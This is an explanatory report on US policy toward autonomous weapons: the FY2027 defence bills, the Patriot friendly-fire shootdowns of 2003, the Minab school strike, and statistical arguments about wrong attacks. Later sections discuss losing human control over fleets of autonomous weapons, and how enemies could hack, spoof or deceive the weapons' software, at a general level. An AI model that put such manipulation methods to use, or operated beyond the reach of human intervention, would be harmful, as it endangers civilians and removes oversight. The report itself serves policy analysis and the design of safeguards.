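None of these polls links public opinion to a decision to buy or reject a weapon. They would show the same majority against machines that kill on their own whether nervous officials were following the polls or ignoring them. The influence of science fiction is even harder to trace. Journalists often refer to it, and Breaking Defense wrote that the 2023 directive might look like the Terminator at first glance but was really more like R2-D2. Such comparisons may affect how readers picture these weapons, but they don't explain why a programme office chose one drone over another.

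In the purchasing decision most clearly connected to worries about autonomous weapons, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because it wanted a less cautious supplier. Anthropic's stated worries were also quite different from those in films about robots.

The influence of opinion on legislation is better documented. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) quotes a speaker who said that Congress was "responding to a public and allied concern" about the country's legal and ethical exposure. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the same legislation to the Anthropic dispute. However, both reports concern rules that Congress might impose, and a lawmaker who supports rules for a weapon can still vote to fund it.

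Congress is willing to pay for drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, about half of it for a Pentagon group that develops and buys drones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The administration wanted another $53.6 billion to expand drone production through a special budget bill, but in early December that bill appeared to have no chance of passing, Defense Daily reported. These sums cover drones with every degree of autonomy, so they don't show support for unsupervised ones. But Congress would be unlikely to spend billions on drones if it had a general fear of military robots.

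### The restrictions in the fiscal 2027 defence bills

The annual defence authorisation act sets Pentagon policy and approves spending levels. Both chambers' versions for fiscal year 2027 address autonomous weapons, and the Senate's is stricter. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has one section on policy for autonomous weapons and AI and another on human oversight of the use of force.

The Senate text keeps the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds a second standard, that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Liang explains that it also tries to define what human judgment requires in practice. People must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe, and the weapon must give them enough data to monitor it. Bloomberg Law described the measure as essentially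 a ban on using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The directive already requires such judgment, so the main change would be to make that requirement law.

The demand for supervision could have a larger effect. Read strictly, it would rule out the radar-hunting drone, because nobody can intervene once the drone loses its link. It could also be read as requiring only that the drone accept supervision whenever a link is available. This looser reading fits the rest of the bill better, since the Senate committee also wants to write the existing senior review into law, and that review can approve unsupervised weapons. The committee even urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

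The bills the committee borrowed from show the same mixture of enthusiasm and caution. Liang traces most of the committee's text to a bill that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, both Democrats, introduced on 8 June. This appears to be the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), whose full title includes both a policy of "maximizing autonomy" and requirements to review and verify it. Other parts come from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which defines autonomous weapons almost exactly as the directive does.

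The only military use of autonomy that the committee's text would ban outright is letting AI or autonomous technology decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The text would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill.

The House version has a wider scope and weaker rules. According to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1513 would direct the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, even when a person makes the final choice. Software that lists targets for human planners would fall under the policy for the first time. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of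 the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change."

Clark's explanation of the House proposal is an example of ordinary professional concern. He said the Pentagon had used AI heavily to plan strikes in the war with Iran. In conventional planning, many specialists check one another's work, but it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system arrived at its plan. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, agreed that Congress should oversee such tools but worried that it would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved. Both men were discussing whether people could check the software, and they would be less concerned if people could.

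In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco complained on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation that the House had failed to strengthen human oversight and control.

Some of the concern in Congress is about the people in charge. Liang attributes the Senate's recent interest to unease over the Trump administration's revisions of military AI policy, including Hegseth's order that suppliers accept any lawful use. A senator could accept an autonomous weapon under one defense secretary and want strict rules for it under another. But party politics can't be the whole explanation, because the Republican majority on the Senate committee included the Democrats' text in its own draft.

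We can learn much less from the votes on the full bills, because each bill runs to hundreds of sections and a vote for or against it isn't a vote on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12, but the full House passed it by only 216 to 212 on 22 July, after Republicans had arranged to attach an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. The Senate committee approved its version by 18 to 9. On 14 July a motion to limit debate on taking up that bill failed in the Senate despite a 50 to 46 majority, and senators had still not taken up the bill by mid-November.

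Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that the final package might appear within days. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for half a century, so some version will probably become law, but the article didn't say whether the provisions on autonomous weapons had survived. Greenberg Traurig notes that if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic leadership. Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate text, would then be in line to lead the Armed Services Committee.

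### Records that could separate fear from judgment

The bills show that lawmakers want more control over autonomous weapons, but they don't explain why the Pentagon hasn't publicly approved a fully autonomous one. Finding out why would require records from inside the programmes.

| Record | What would suggest ordinary judgment | What would suggest something else |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of possible weapons | A semi-autonomous design did the job well enough or cost less | The autonomous design came out ahead and officials rejected it without a military reason |
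| Test results, with the pass mark set beforehand | The weapon failed | The weapon passed and officials then raised the pass mark |
| Draft requests for senior review, including abandoned ones | The programme office no longer needed the weapon | The office gave up because it believed in a ban that did not exist |
| Messages about press coverage | Officials discussed publicity after deciding on other grounds | Officials changed or cancelled the weapon to avoid bad headlines |

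The dates on these papers would matter as much as the reasons in them, because an official who cancels a weapon over bad publicity may later cite its error rate, which sounds more respectable. That explanation is believable if the test report came before the cancellation, but much less so if a newspaper story came first and nobody ordered a test until after it appeared.

Abandoned requests would be the hardest to find, because the reports that Congress already requires would not include a weapon that a programme office decided never to propose. An inspector with access to classified files could ask each office which autonomous designs it had considered since 2012, who had dropped them and what reason was recorded that week.

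## Small-scale harm and the risk of hitting the wrong target

A drone whose sensors, motor and warhead all work as intended can still hit an ambulance, an allied vehicle or a surrendering soldier. Much of the professional caution about autonomous weapons concerns mistakes on this scale, in which one weapon makes one bad attack. Armed forces have made many such mistakes, nearly always with weapons that people directed or supervised. These cases show how targeting goes wrong, but they give little idea of how often a weapon would err on its own.

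### How an attack goes wrong

The simplest mistake is misclassification, where the operator or the software takes one kind of object for another. For example, the radar-hunting drone might match a civilian airport's radar to a military entry in its library. The victims can be friendly troops or civilians.

A correct classification can also lead to a wrong attack. Software could correctly recognise a soldier's uniform and rifle but miss that the soldier is surrendering. Similarly, if a civilian climbs onto an army truck for a lift, the software would still be right to classify it as an army truck, but an attack would kill someone the planners didn't expect to be there.

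Other attacks go wrong because information about the target is out of date. A vehicle can drive away in minutes, and a building's use can change over several years. An autonomous weapon might handle such changes better than a cruise missile aimed at fixed coordinates, because its sensors examine the target just before the strike. But if it relies on an old map of schools and hospitals, its sensors may not correct the map's errors.

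A weapon can also hit the right target and kill too many people nearby. If a drone correctly identifies and destroys an enemy radar beside a crowded clinic, killing people inside the clinic, a count of wrongly chosen targets would not include those deaths.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects with radar and classifies them by computer. According to MIT Technology Review, it shows the results to its crew as icons on a screen and sends coded queries that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF). During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

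The fullest public account of either case is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, two Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The system queried the object and received no reply.

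The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence at the object, which was the Tornado. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* named the aircraft's crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Barry Main and David Rhys Williams. Both died instantly, before either had started to eject.

The computer had classified the jet partly by its flight path and partly by its lack of response to identification signals. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types available around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

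The Tornado sent no IFF reply because its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. There were procedures for an aircraft with a broken IFF, but the crew didn't know theirs was broken.

All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted signal, which might still have saved the Tornado's crew, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to the inquiry, a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified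 the jet as its flight path changed. But the battery's crew followed their rules of engagement, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the faulty transponder, Aerospace Daily & Defense Report wrote. The British inquiry listed it as one of eight contributory factors, and its longer list is more useful to anyone designing a weapon. Repairing every transponder would help, but the next one to fail would put another crew in the same danger if the computer still treated a silent, descending aircraft as a missile. (The inquiry also listed "autonomous" operation of the battery. It meant that the crew was working apart from its headquarters, not that the missile chose its own target.)

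The second aircraft was a U.S. Navy F/A-18C Hornet. Its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). This time the Patriot system classified the jet as an attacking ballistic missile. Much less is public about the crew's role, but the title of an entry in the AI Incident Database's *Report 2503* says the pilot died after "approval to fire", which suggests that a person authorised the launch.

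In a third incident, a U.S. pilot bombed a Patriot radar after mistaking the battery for an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that the Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the pilot's aircraft first. So a person also misidentified a target in these accidents, prompted by a machine's mistake.

The Defense Science Board (2005), an expert panel that advises the Pentagon, studied Patriot's performance throughout the war and judged the missile defence a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and stopped eight and probably the ninth. The board warned that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents, but it identified three shortfalls.

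The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Air-defence systems also did not share information well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and its crews had learned to trust the software. That design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

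Neither shootdown was carried out by a fully autonomous weapon. In the Tornado case, the computer mislabeled the aircraft, and the crew had a minute and little other information to check the label. Their training to trust the system also encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should doubt it. Requiring a person's approval did little to protect the Tornado.

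### Why a rare error can still cause many wrong attacks

After the shootdowns, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked the Los Angeles Times why Patriots were firing at aircraft at all. The coalition controlled the sky, he said, so "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British." Coyle was pointing to the base rate, the proportion of objects in an area that are enemy targets. When it is tiny, even a very accurate weapon can attack more wrong targets than right ones.

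Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon examines 10,000 friendly or civilian objects and 10 enemy ones. If it mistakes 0.1% of the friendly or civilian objects for targets and detects 90% of the enemy ones, it will make about 10 wrong attacks and 9 right ones. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the weapon correctly identifies 99.9% of non-targets, yet more than half of its attacks would be wrong. If it carried only one warhead and dived onto the first match, it would have about a 53% chance of hitting a friendly or civilian object.

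The general formula is short. If *f* is the false-alarm rate, *d* the detection rate, *N* the number of harmless objects and *E* the number of enemy ones, then

wrong attacks ÷ right attacks = (*f* × *N*) ÷ (*d* × *E*).

The illustrative figures below keep the same weapon, with the same two rates, and change only what is around it.

| Harmless objects | Enemy objects | Wrong attacks | Right attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
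|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 900 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 1% |

The top row could describe a few rocket launchers hidden in a busy province, and the bottom row a radar site in a nearly empty desert. An officer who chooses the search area therefore also chooses, perhaps without realising it, what share of the weapon's attacks will be on the wrong target. The error rate a manufacturer measures on a test range full of targets is a poor guide to the error rate on a street where almost nobody is a combatant.

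When enemies are rare, better detection hardly lowers the share of attacks that hit the wrong target. If the weapon in the original example found all 10 enemy objects instead of 9, it would still make 10 wrong attacks. To limit it to one wrong attack for every 100 right ones, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 110,000.

A stricter setting could also reduce wrong attacks, but the weapon would miss more enemy objects. If the setting cuts false alarms to 0.01% and detection to 60%, for example, the weapon makes one wrong attack and six right ones, and it misses four enemy objects instead of one. A commander hunting supply trucks might accept that, but a Patriot crew might not, because a missile it fails to stop could kill the people it is there to protect. So no single false-alarm rate is acceptable for every weapon.

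This simplified example assumes that the weapon examines each object once, attacks everything it classifies as an enemy, and makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere. But real errors cluster. For example, a weapon that mistakes one model of bus for a missile launcher may do so every time it detects that model. An enemy will also hide or use disguises, which lowers the detection rate and can raise the false-alarm rate.

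Patriot's record is a real example of the same effect. The batteries engaged nine enemy missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of those 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. Yet those two aircraft were lost over 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,000. The error rate per observation was even lower. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries in the field had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could bring a few down.

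A soldier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would do as much harm as the machine. But soldiers can use knowledge that isn't in the sensor data, and one who knows that the enemy has no aircraft in the sky can demand much stronger evidence before firing. Engineers can build such knowledge into software too, and the British inquiry's call for criteria based on Iraq's own missiles was a modest example. But they have to anticipate the need for it before the weapon is launched.

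### Mistakes that people have made

In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down. The incident is probably the best-known counterexample to the assumption that a human decision protects civilians. As with the Tornado, the people who fired believed they were defending themselves.

Whether a case like this supports more automation depends on what the crew's displays showed. If the displays were right and the crew misread them, software acting on the data might have held fire. But if the displays were wrong, replacing the crew would have removed the only people who could have doubted them.

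People also attack the wrong buildings after days of planning. In 1999 an American air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, according to *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a March 2026 New York Times report by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification, although drone operators can watch a target before they fire.

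These cases are good evidence that a person's involvement does not make an attack safe, but they do not show that a machine would have done better. An autonomous weapon with the same wrong map of Belgrade might have hit the same building.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. Officers had given the missiles the school as their target, and there is no sign that the missiles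 malfunctioned.

The targeting information was out of date. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, but it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. One American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Officers at Central Command drew up the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

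Several later checks could have caught the error. Cohen, citing unnamed sources, reported that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, but that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, work that would once have taken weeks or months had to be done in days.

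The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school. A review might not have saved it, but the teams' job included mapping the civilians around a target.

In September a UN fact-finding mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime, and reached the same conclusion about another American strike that day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The mission's report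 isn't binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on it, and a senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians."

### What investigators have found about AI at Minab

The Pentagon has not published its own findings, which its investigators submitted to Central Command in a report in April. In October, officials were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public's knowledge of AI's role therefore comes mostly from anonymous officials.

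Those officials say that the military used Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and uses AI to help commanders plan attacks. Maven's data still had the school under its old military classification, and the system included it among the targets recommended for the first day. The officials say that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this.

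Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The Los Angeles Times quotes a person familiar with the work as saying the tools have already caught some anomalies.

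In March, officials had told Barnes and colleagues that the error was probably not the result of new technology. Both accounts can be right. The wrong label was years old when Maven received it, so the school could become a target without the AI misidentifying anything. But if staff expected the AI to catch old labels, they may have checked less carefully. Barnes and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Investigators have not publicly tied Claude to the choice of the school.

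No investigator has publicly established that AI independently selected the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also says the available reporting doesn't establish this, and reports that Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, insisted that people kept the final authority over what to attack. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all had roles in the process. Minab was therefore a human-directed strike in which, according to officials, people relied too heavily on software. It would be unfair for critics to cite it as an attack by an autonomous weapon, or for supporters of autonomy to treat it as a purely human mistake that better software would have prevented.

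The case also shows how automated checking could fail. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, suggests that AI could corroborate data by comparing several sources. That would help if one source were a recent photograph of the playground, but if every source had copied the same outdated database entry, the software would find that they agreed and miss that the target was a school.

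### What a fair comparison would measure

No published study appears to have compared how often autonomous and human-directed weapons attack the wrong target on the same missions under similar conditions. Armed forces may hold classified results. The inquiries into Patriot and Minab examined particular failures, so they couldn't show how often people in the same position had correctly held their fire.

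Comparing these disasters is misleading without knowing how many opportunities for error each involved. For Patriot, the 41,000 friendly sorties give a rough count, but the Vincennes case by itself provides none. For Minab, the first day's total of 1,000 targets isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how many of the others were also wrong.

A useful trial would compare at least three groups with the same sensors, information and time: people choosing targets without recognition software, people using it, and the software working alone. The second group matters because the real alternative to an unsupervised weapon is often a supervised one. The scenarios would have to include surrendering soldiers, civilians beside valid targets, old database entries, friendly aircraft with broken transponders, and an opponent who tries to deceive both the people and the machine.

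The testers would record how many harmless objects each group encountered and how many of those it attacked. They would also count the enemy targets it missed, the people its attacks would have killed, and the losses its own side would have suffered while it hesitated. Counting deaths matters because a group that mistakenly attacked one school could kill more civilians than a group that mistakenly attacked several empty trucks. The count should also include the harm from accurate attacks on valid targets.

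The results would also need to be separate for each setting. In the illustrative example, changing the mix of objects raised the share of wrong attacks from 1% to 92% with the same weapon. Software might beat soldiers at recognising warships on the open sea but do far worse at telling a fighter from a farmer. An average of the two results would not help an officer decide whether to launch.

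## Large-scale harm from shared faults, escalation and loss of control

A thousand drones with the same software can all make the same mistake at once, perhaps with nobody in a position to stop them, whereas soldiers with the same training make different mistakes at different times. Harm on that scale could come from a fault in every copy of a weapon, from an enemy who hacks or deceives the weapons, or from opposing systems that draw two countries into a wider fight. Someone could also cause it deliberately by using a cheap swarm to kill large numbers of people.

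No large-scale disaster caused by fully autonomous weapons is publicly known, so the evidence comes from other machines, games and arithmetic. It is strongest for shared faults, which have already disabled other complex equipment, and weakest for weapons that attack their makers.

### How much a weapon can do before someone stops it

Scharre (2016) argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the harm from a failure depends on how much damage the weapon can do before a person stops it, which he called its "damage potential". This rises with the size of the warhead, the number of shots the weapon carries, the speed of its attacks, the area it can reach and the delay before an operator can correct it. He added that a military must consider all the weapons of the same type that are in operation, because a software flaw in one is probably in all of them.

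A rough formula captures most of the argument. If *N* weapons share a fault, each carries *M* missiles and finds a wrong target *r* times an hour, and people need *t* hours to stop them, then

wrong attacks = *N* × the smaller of *M* and (*r* × *t*).

Suppose that 50 drones carry four missiles each and that a fault makes each drone find a wrong target every half-hour. If operators stop the drones after an hour, the drones will have made 100 wrong attacks. If nobody can reach them, they will make 200 before their missiles run out. If one person had to approve every attack and recognised the problem after the first strike, there would be only one wrong attack.

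Scharre compared four weapons that could all use the same software to recognise enemy radars. The first two exist, and the others are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Who selects the radar? | What a recognition fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | A person, before launch | Hit one wrong object near the intended radar |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | The weapon | Hit one wrong object anywhere in a wide area |
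| Reusable drone that asks before each shot | A person, during the flight | Send a missile astray before the operator refuses further shots |
| Reusable drone that doesn't ask | The weapon | Attack wrong objects until it has no missiles left |

After a mistake, the crew can stop launching HARMs or Harpies but may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air. Scharre puts the Harpy's endurance at more than two and a half hours, while CSIS puts it at nine. The radar-hunting drone described earlier is most like a Harpy, so the number already in the air limits the damage.

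The comparison assumes that a person will notice the fault, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 give mixed support for that assumption. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept its batteries on standby so that they wouldn't fire automatically. It couldn't have paused fully autonomous weapons beyond radio range in this way. Yet ten days later a Patriot shot down the American Hornet. According to Scharre, the battery displayed a false missile track, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and its crew brought it to "ready". The battery was in an automatic firing mode, and the crew either didn't know or had forgotten that this step would make it fire.

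Scharre still credits people with keeping two shootdowns from becoming many. He can't prove it, but an American pilot bombed a Patriot radar that was tracking him only a day after the Tornado's loss, which suggests that the danger had not gone away. Commanders also have reason to worry about this danger because their own troops could be the victims. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* says that the possibility of friendly fire faster than people can intervene encourages militaries to keep a person in the process as a fail-safe. This would be a good military reason for the Pentagon's caution.

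### One fault in a thousand weapons

Suppose a military sends out 1,000 autonomous weapons, each with a 0.1% chance of attacking a wrong target during the mission. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001, or one. This average is the same whether the weapons fail separately or all together, but the possible outcomes are very different.

If the failures are independent, the chance of exactly *k* of them is

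C(1000, *k*) × 0.001^*k* × 0.999^(1000 − *k*),

where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* weapons out of 1,000. Nearly three-quarters of missions would have no failure or one. The chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. The chance of 100 or more is so small that, written as a decimal, it starts with about 160 zeros.

Now suppose the weapons never fail separately, but each mission has a 0.1% chance of exposing a flaw in the software they all use. Nothing goes wrong in 999 missions out of 1,000, but in the other one, all 1,000 weapons attack wrong targets.

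| | Independent failures | Shared fault | Shared fault, with launches in ten groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no failure | 37% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Worst plausible case | Fewer than 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

The last column assumes that the fault appears in the first group and that someone notices it before the second group launches. Launching in groups would not reduce independent failures, but it would make a shared fault much less destructive. Using two programs with unrelated flaws would also help. If each ran on 500 weapons, the average number of failures would still be one, but the chance of losing all 1,000 weapons would fall to one in a million.

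Real weapons would fail both individually and all together. If each weapon had a 0.09% chance of failing alone on a mission and the whole fleet had a 0.01% chance of failing together, the average would still be about one failure per mission. A general who saw only that average would not know that every weapon could fail at once in one mission out of 10,000.

Shared faults do occur in military equipment. Scharre, citing a retired Air Force general's televised remarks, reports that eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Testers had not discovered the fault, although the date line's location was well known. The failure endangered the aircraft and their pilots but did not cause an attack. A shared fault could likewise send 1,000 drones into the sea without killing anyone.

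Different machines can also fail together if they depend on the same thing. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, waves more than 40 feet high came over 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. Two weapons from different manufacturers could similarly rely on the same false map or jammed satellite signal, so buying from a second manufacturer might protect a military less than it would if the weapons failed independently.

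Scharre contrasts this with people, thousands of whom are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. That argument is strong for quick judgments in battle but weaker when people rely on the same bad information, as many planners could have done with the database that listed the school in Minab as a military site. Even then, people usually act at different times, so the later ones have a chance to hear what went wrong.

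He also argues that accidents are inevitable if a military uses such weapons for long enough. This idea comes from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems will sometimes fail in unforeseen ways, and that these failures spread when each part quickly affects the next. If every mission had an independent 0.1% chance of a shared failure, the chance of at least one such failure in 100 missions would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

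The 0.1% rate doesn't come from the theory, and Scharre accepts that nobody can reliably predict the rate. Airliners are also complex and will crash again, yet people fly in them because crashes are rare. The fact that failure is inevitable is therefore a poor reason to reject a weapon. Officials reviewing it would do better to ask how many people a failure could kill before someone stopped it.

### Enemies who look for the fault

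The arithmetic above assumes that a shared fault is triggered by chance. An enemy who finds the fault can instead wait until the weapons are next to friendly troops and trigger it on purpose.

Scharre lists three ways an enemy might manipulate an autonomous weapon: hacking its software, sending it false data (spoofing), or exploiting its predictable behavior without touching the software. For example, an enemy could place a decoy transmitter beside a hospital to attract radar-seeking weapons. A trick that works on one weapon will probably work on every other copy.

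Experiments from around the time of Scharre's report show that attackers can hijack or fool computer systems. In 2015 two hackers revealed that they could remotely take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. Another team produced images that looked like static or wavy lines to people, but that image-recognition software identified as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Neither experiment involved a military weapon or an opponent trying to keep the attackers out, so they don't show that an enemy could take over a protected fleet.

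Enemies deceive people as well, but a soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably suspect a trick, and one who receives the coordinates of his own base will assume an error. Engineers can build similar caution into a weapon, but only against tricks that somebody has foreseen. For example, C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, automatically marks out zones around friendly aircraft where it must not fire.

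A drone without a radio link is harder to hack in flight because attackers cannot send it commands. They would have to corrupt its software before launch, perhaps through a supplier, and its owner could not correct the problem afterward. An operator can stop a supervised drone over its radio link, but an intruder may be able to get in through the same link.

An enemy would almost certainly try to deceive the weapons in any war, usually to make them miss. Turning a whole fleet against its owner would be much harder, and no such case is publicly known. The possibility justifies protecting the software and limiting how many weapons fly unsupervised at once, but it doesn't make a mass takeover likely.

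### The comparison with automated trading

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. American regulators traced this "flash crash" to a program that carried out a sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. Other programs, trading faster than people can react, then helped drive prices down. Researchers disputed this account. In 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation, and an American enforcement official said his conduct had helped create one of the conditions for the crash.

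In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out a flood of unintended orders. The firm's loss came from its own fault, repeated at machine speed. The flash crash, by contrast, involved programs from competing firms, none of which knew how the others' programs would react. Enemies are even less likely than competing firms to show each other their software.

The analogy fails on one essential point because, as Scharre points out, no authority above both sides in a war can order a pause. An exchange can halt trading, and after 2010 American regulators introduced automatic "circuit breakers" that do so when a price falls too fast. On one day in August 2015, these stopped trading more than 1,000 times. A mistaken attack also cannot be reversed afterwards, as some mistaken trades can.

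But comparing drones to trading programs can exaggerate the danger. A trading program can issue orders in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, while a drone needs minutes or hours to reach its target and carries few warheads. A clash between two drone fleets would therefore probably develop more slowly than a market crash, unless the fleets were already close to each other.

Scharre concludes that militaries will have to create their own fail-safes. One fail-safe might limit how many attacks a fleet can make before it must wait for a person. Such a limit wouldn't bind the enemy, and a commander under heavy attack would be tempted to remove it.

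### Escalation between opposing systems

Autonomous weapons could start a war without malfunctioning. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because the munition can't return. A reusable armed drone, however, could patrol a tense border for hours before any fighting has begun. Scharre argues that if the drone correctly identified and destroyed a hostile radar, a machine might in effect have decided to start the fighting.

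The danger grows when both sides have such weapons. For example, one country's drones might attack any ship whose radar locks on to them, while a rival's ships automatically lock on to any drone within 20 kilometres. Each government could call its own rule defensive, but a drone that came within range because of a navigation error could start a naval battle.

A person may notice that an alarm makes no sense. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The system's satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Petrov's case is a good argument for human judgment, though nobody knows whether his superiors would have retaliated if he had reported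 an attack.

RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore these dangers in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players managed a conflict in which AI and autonomous systems took part. They set their systems to different levels of autonomy partly to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempt to calm things down.

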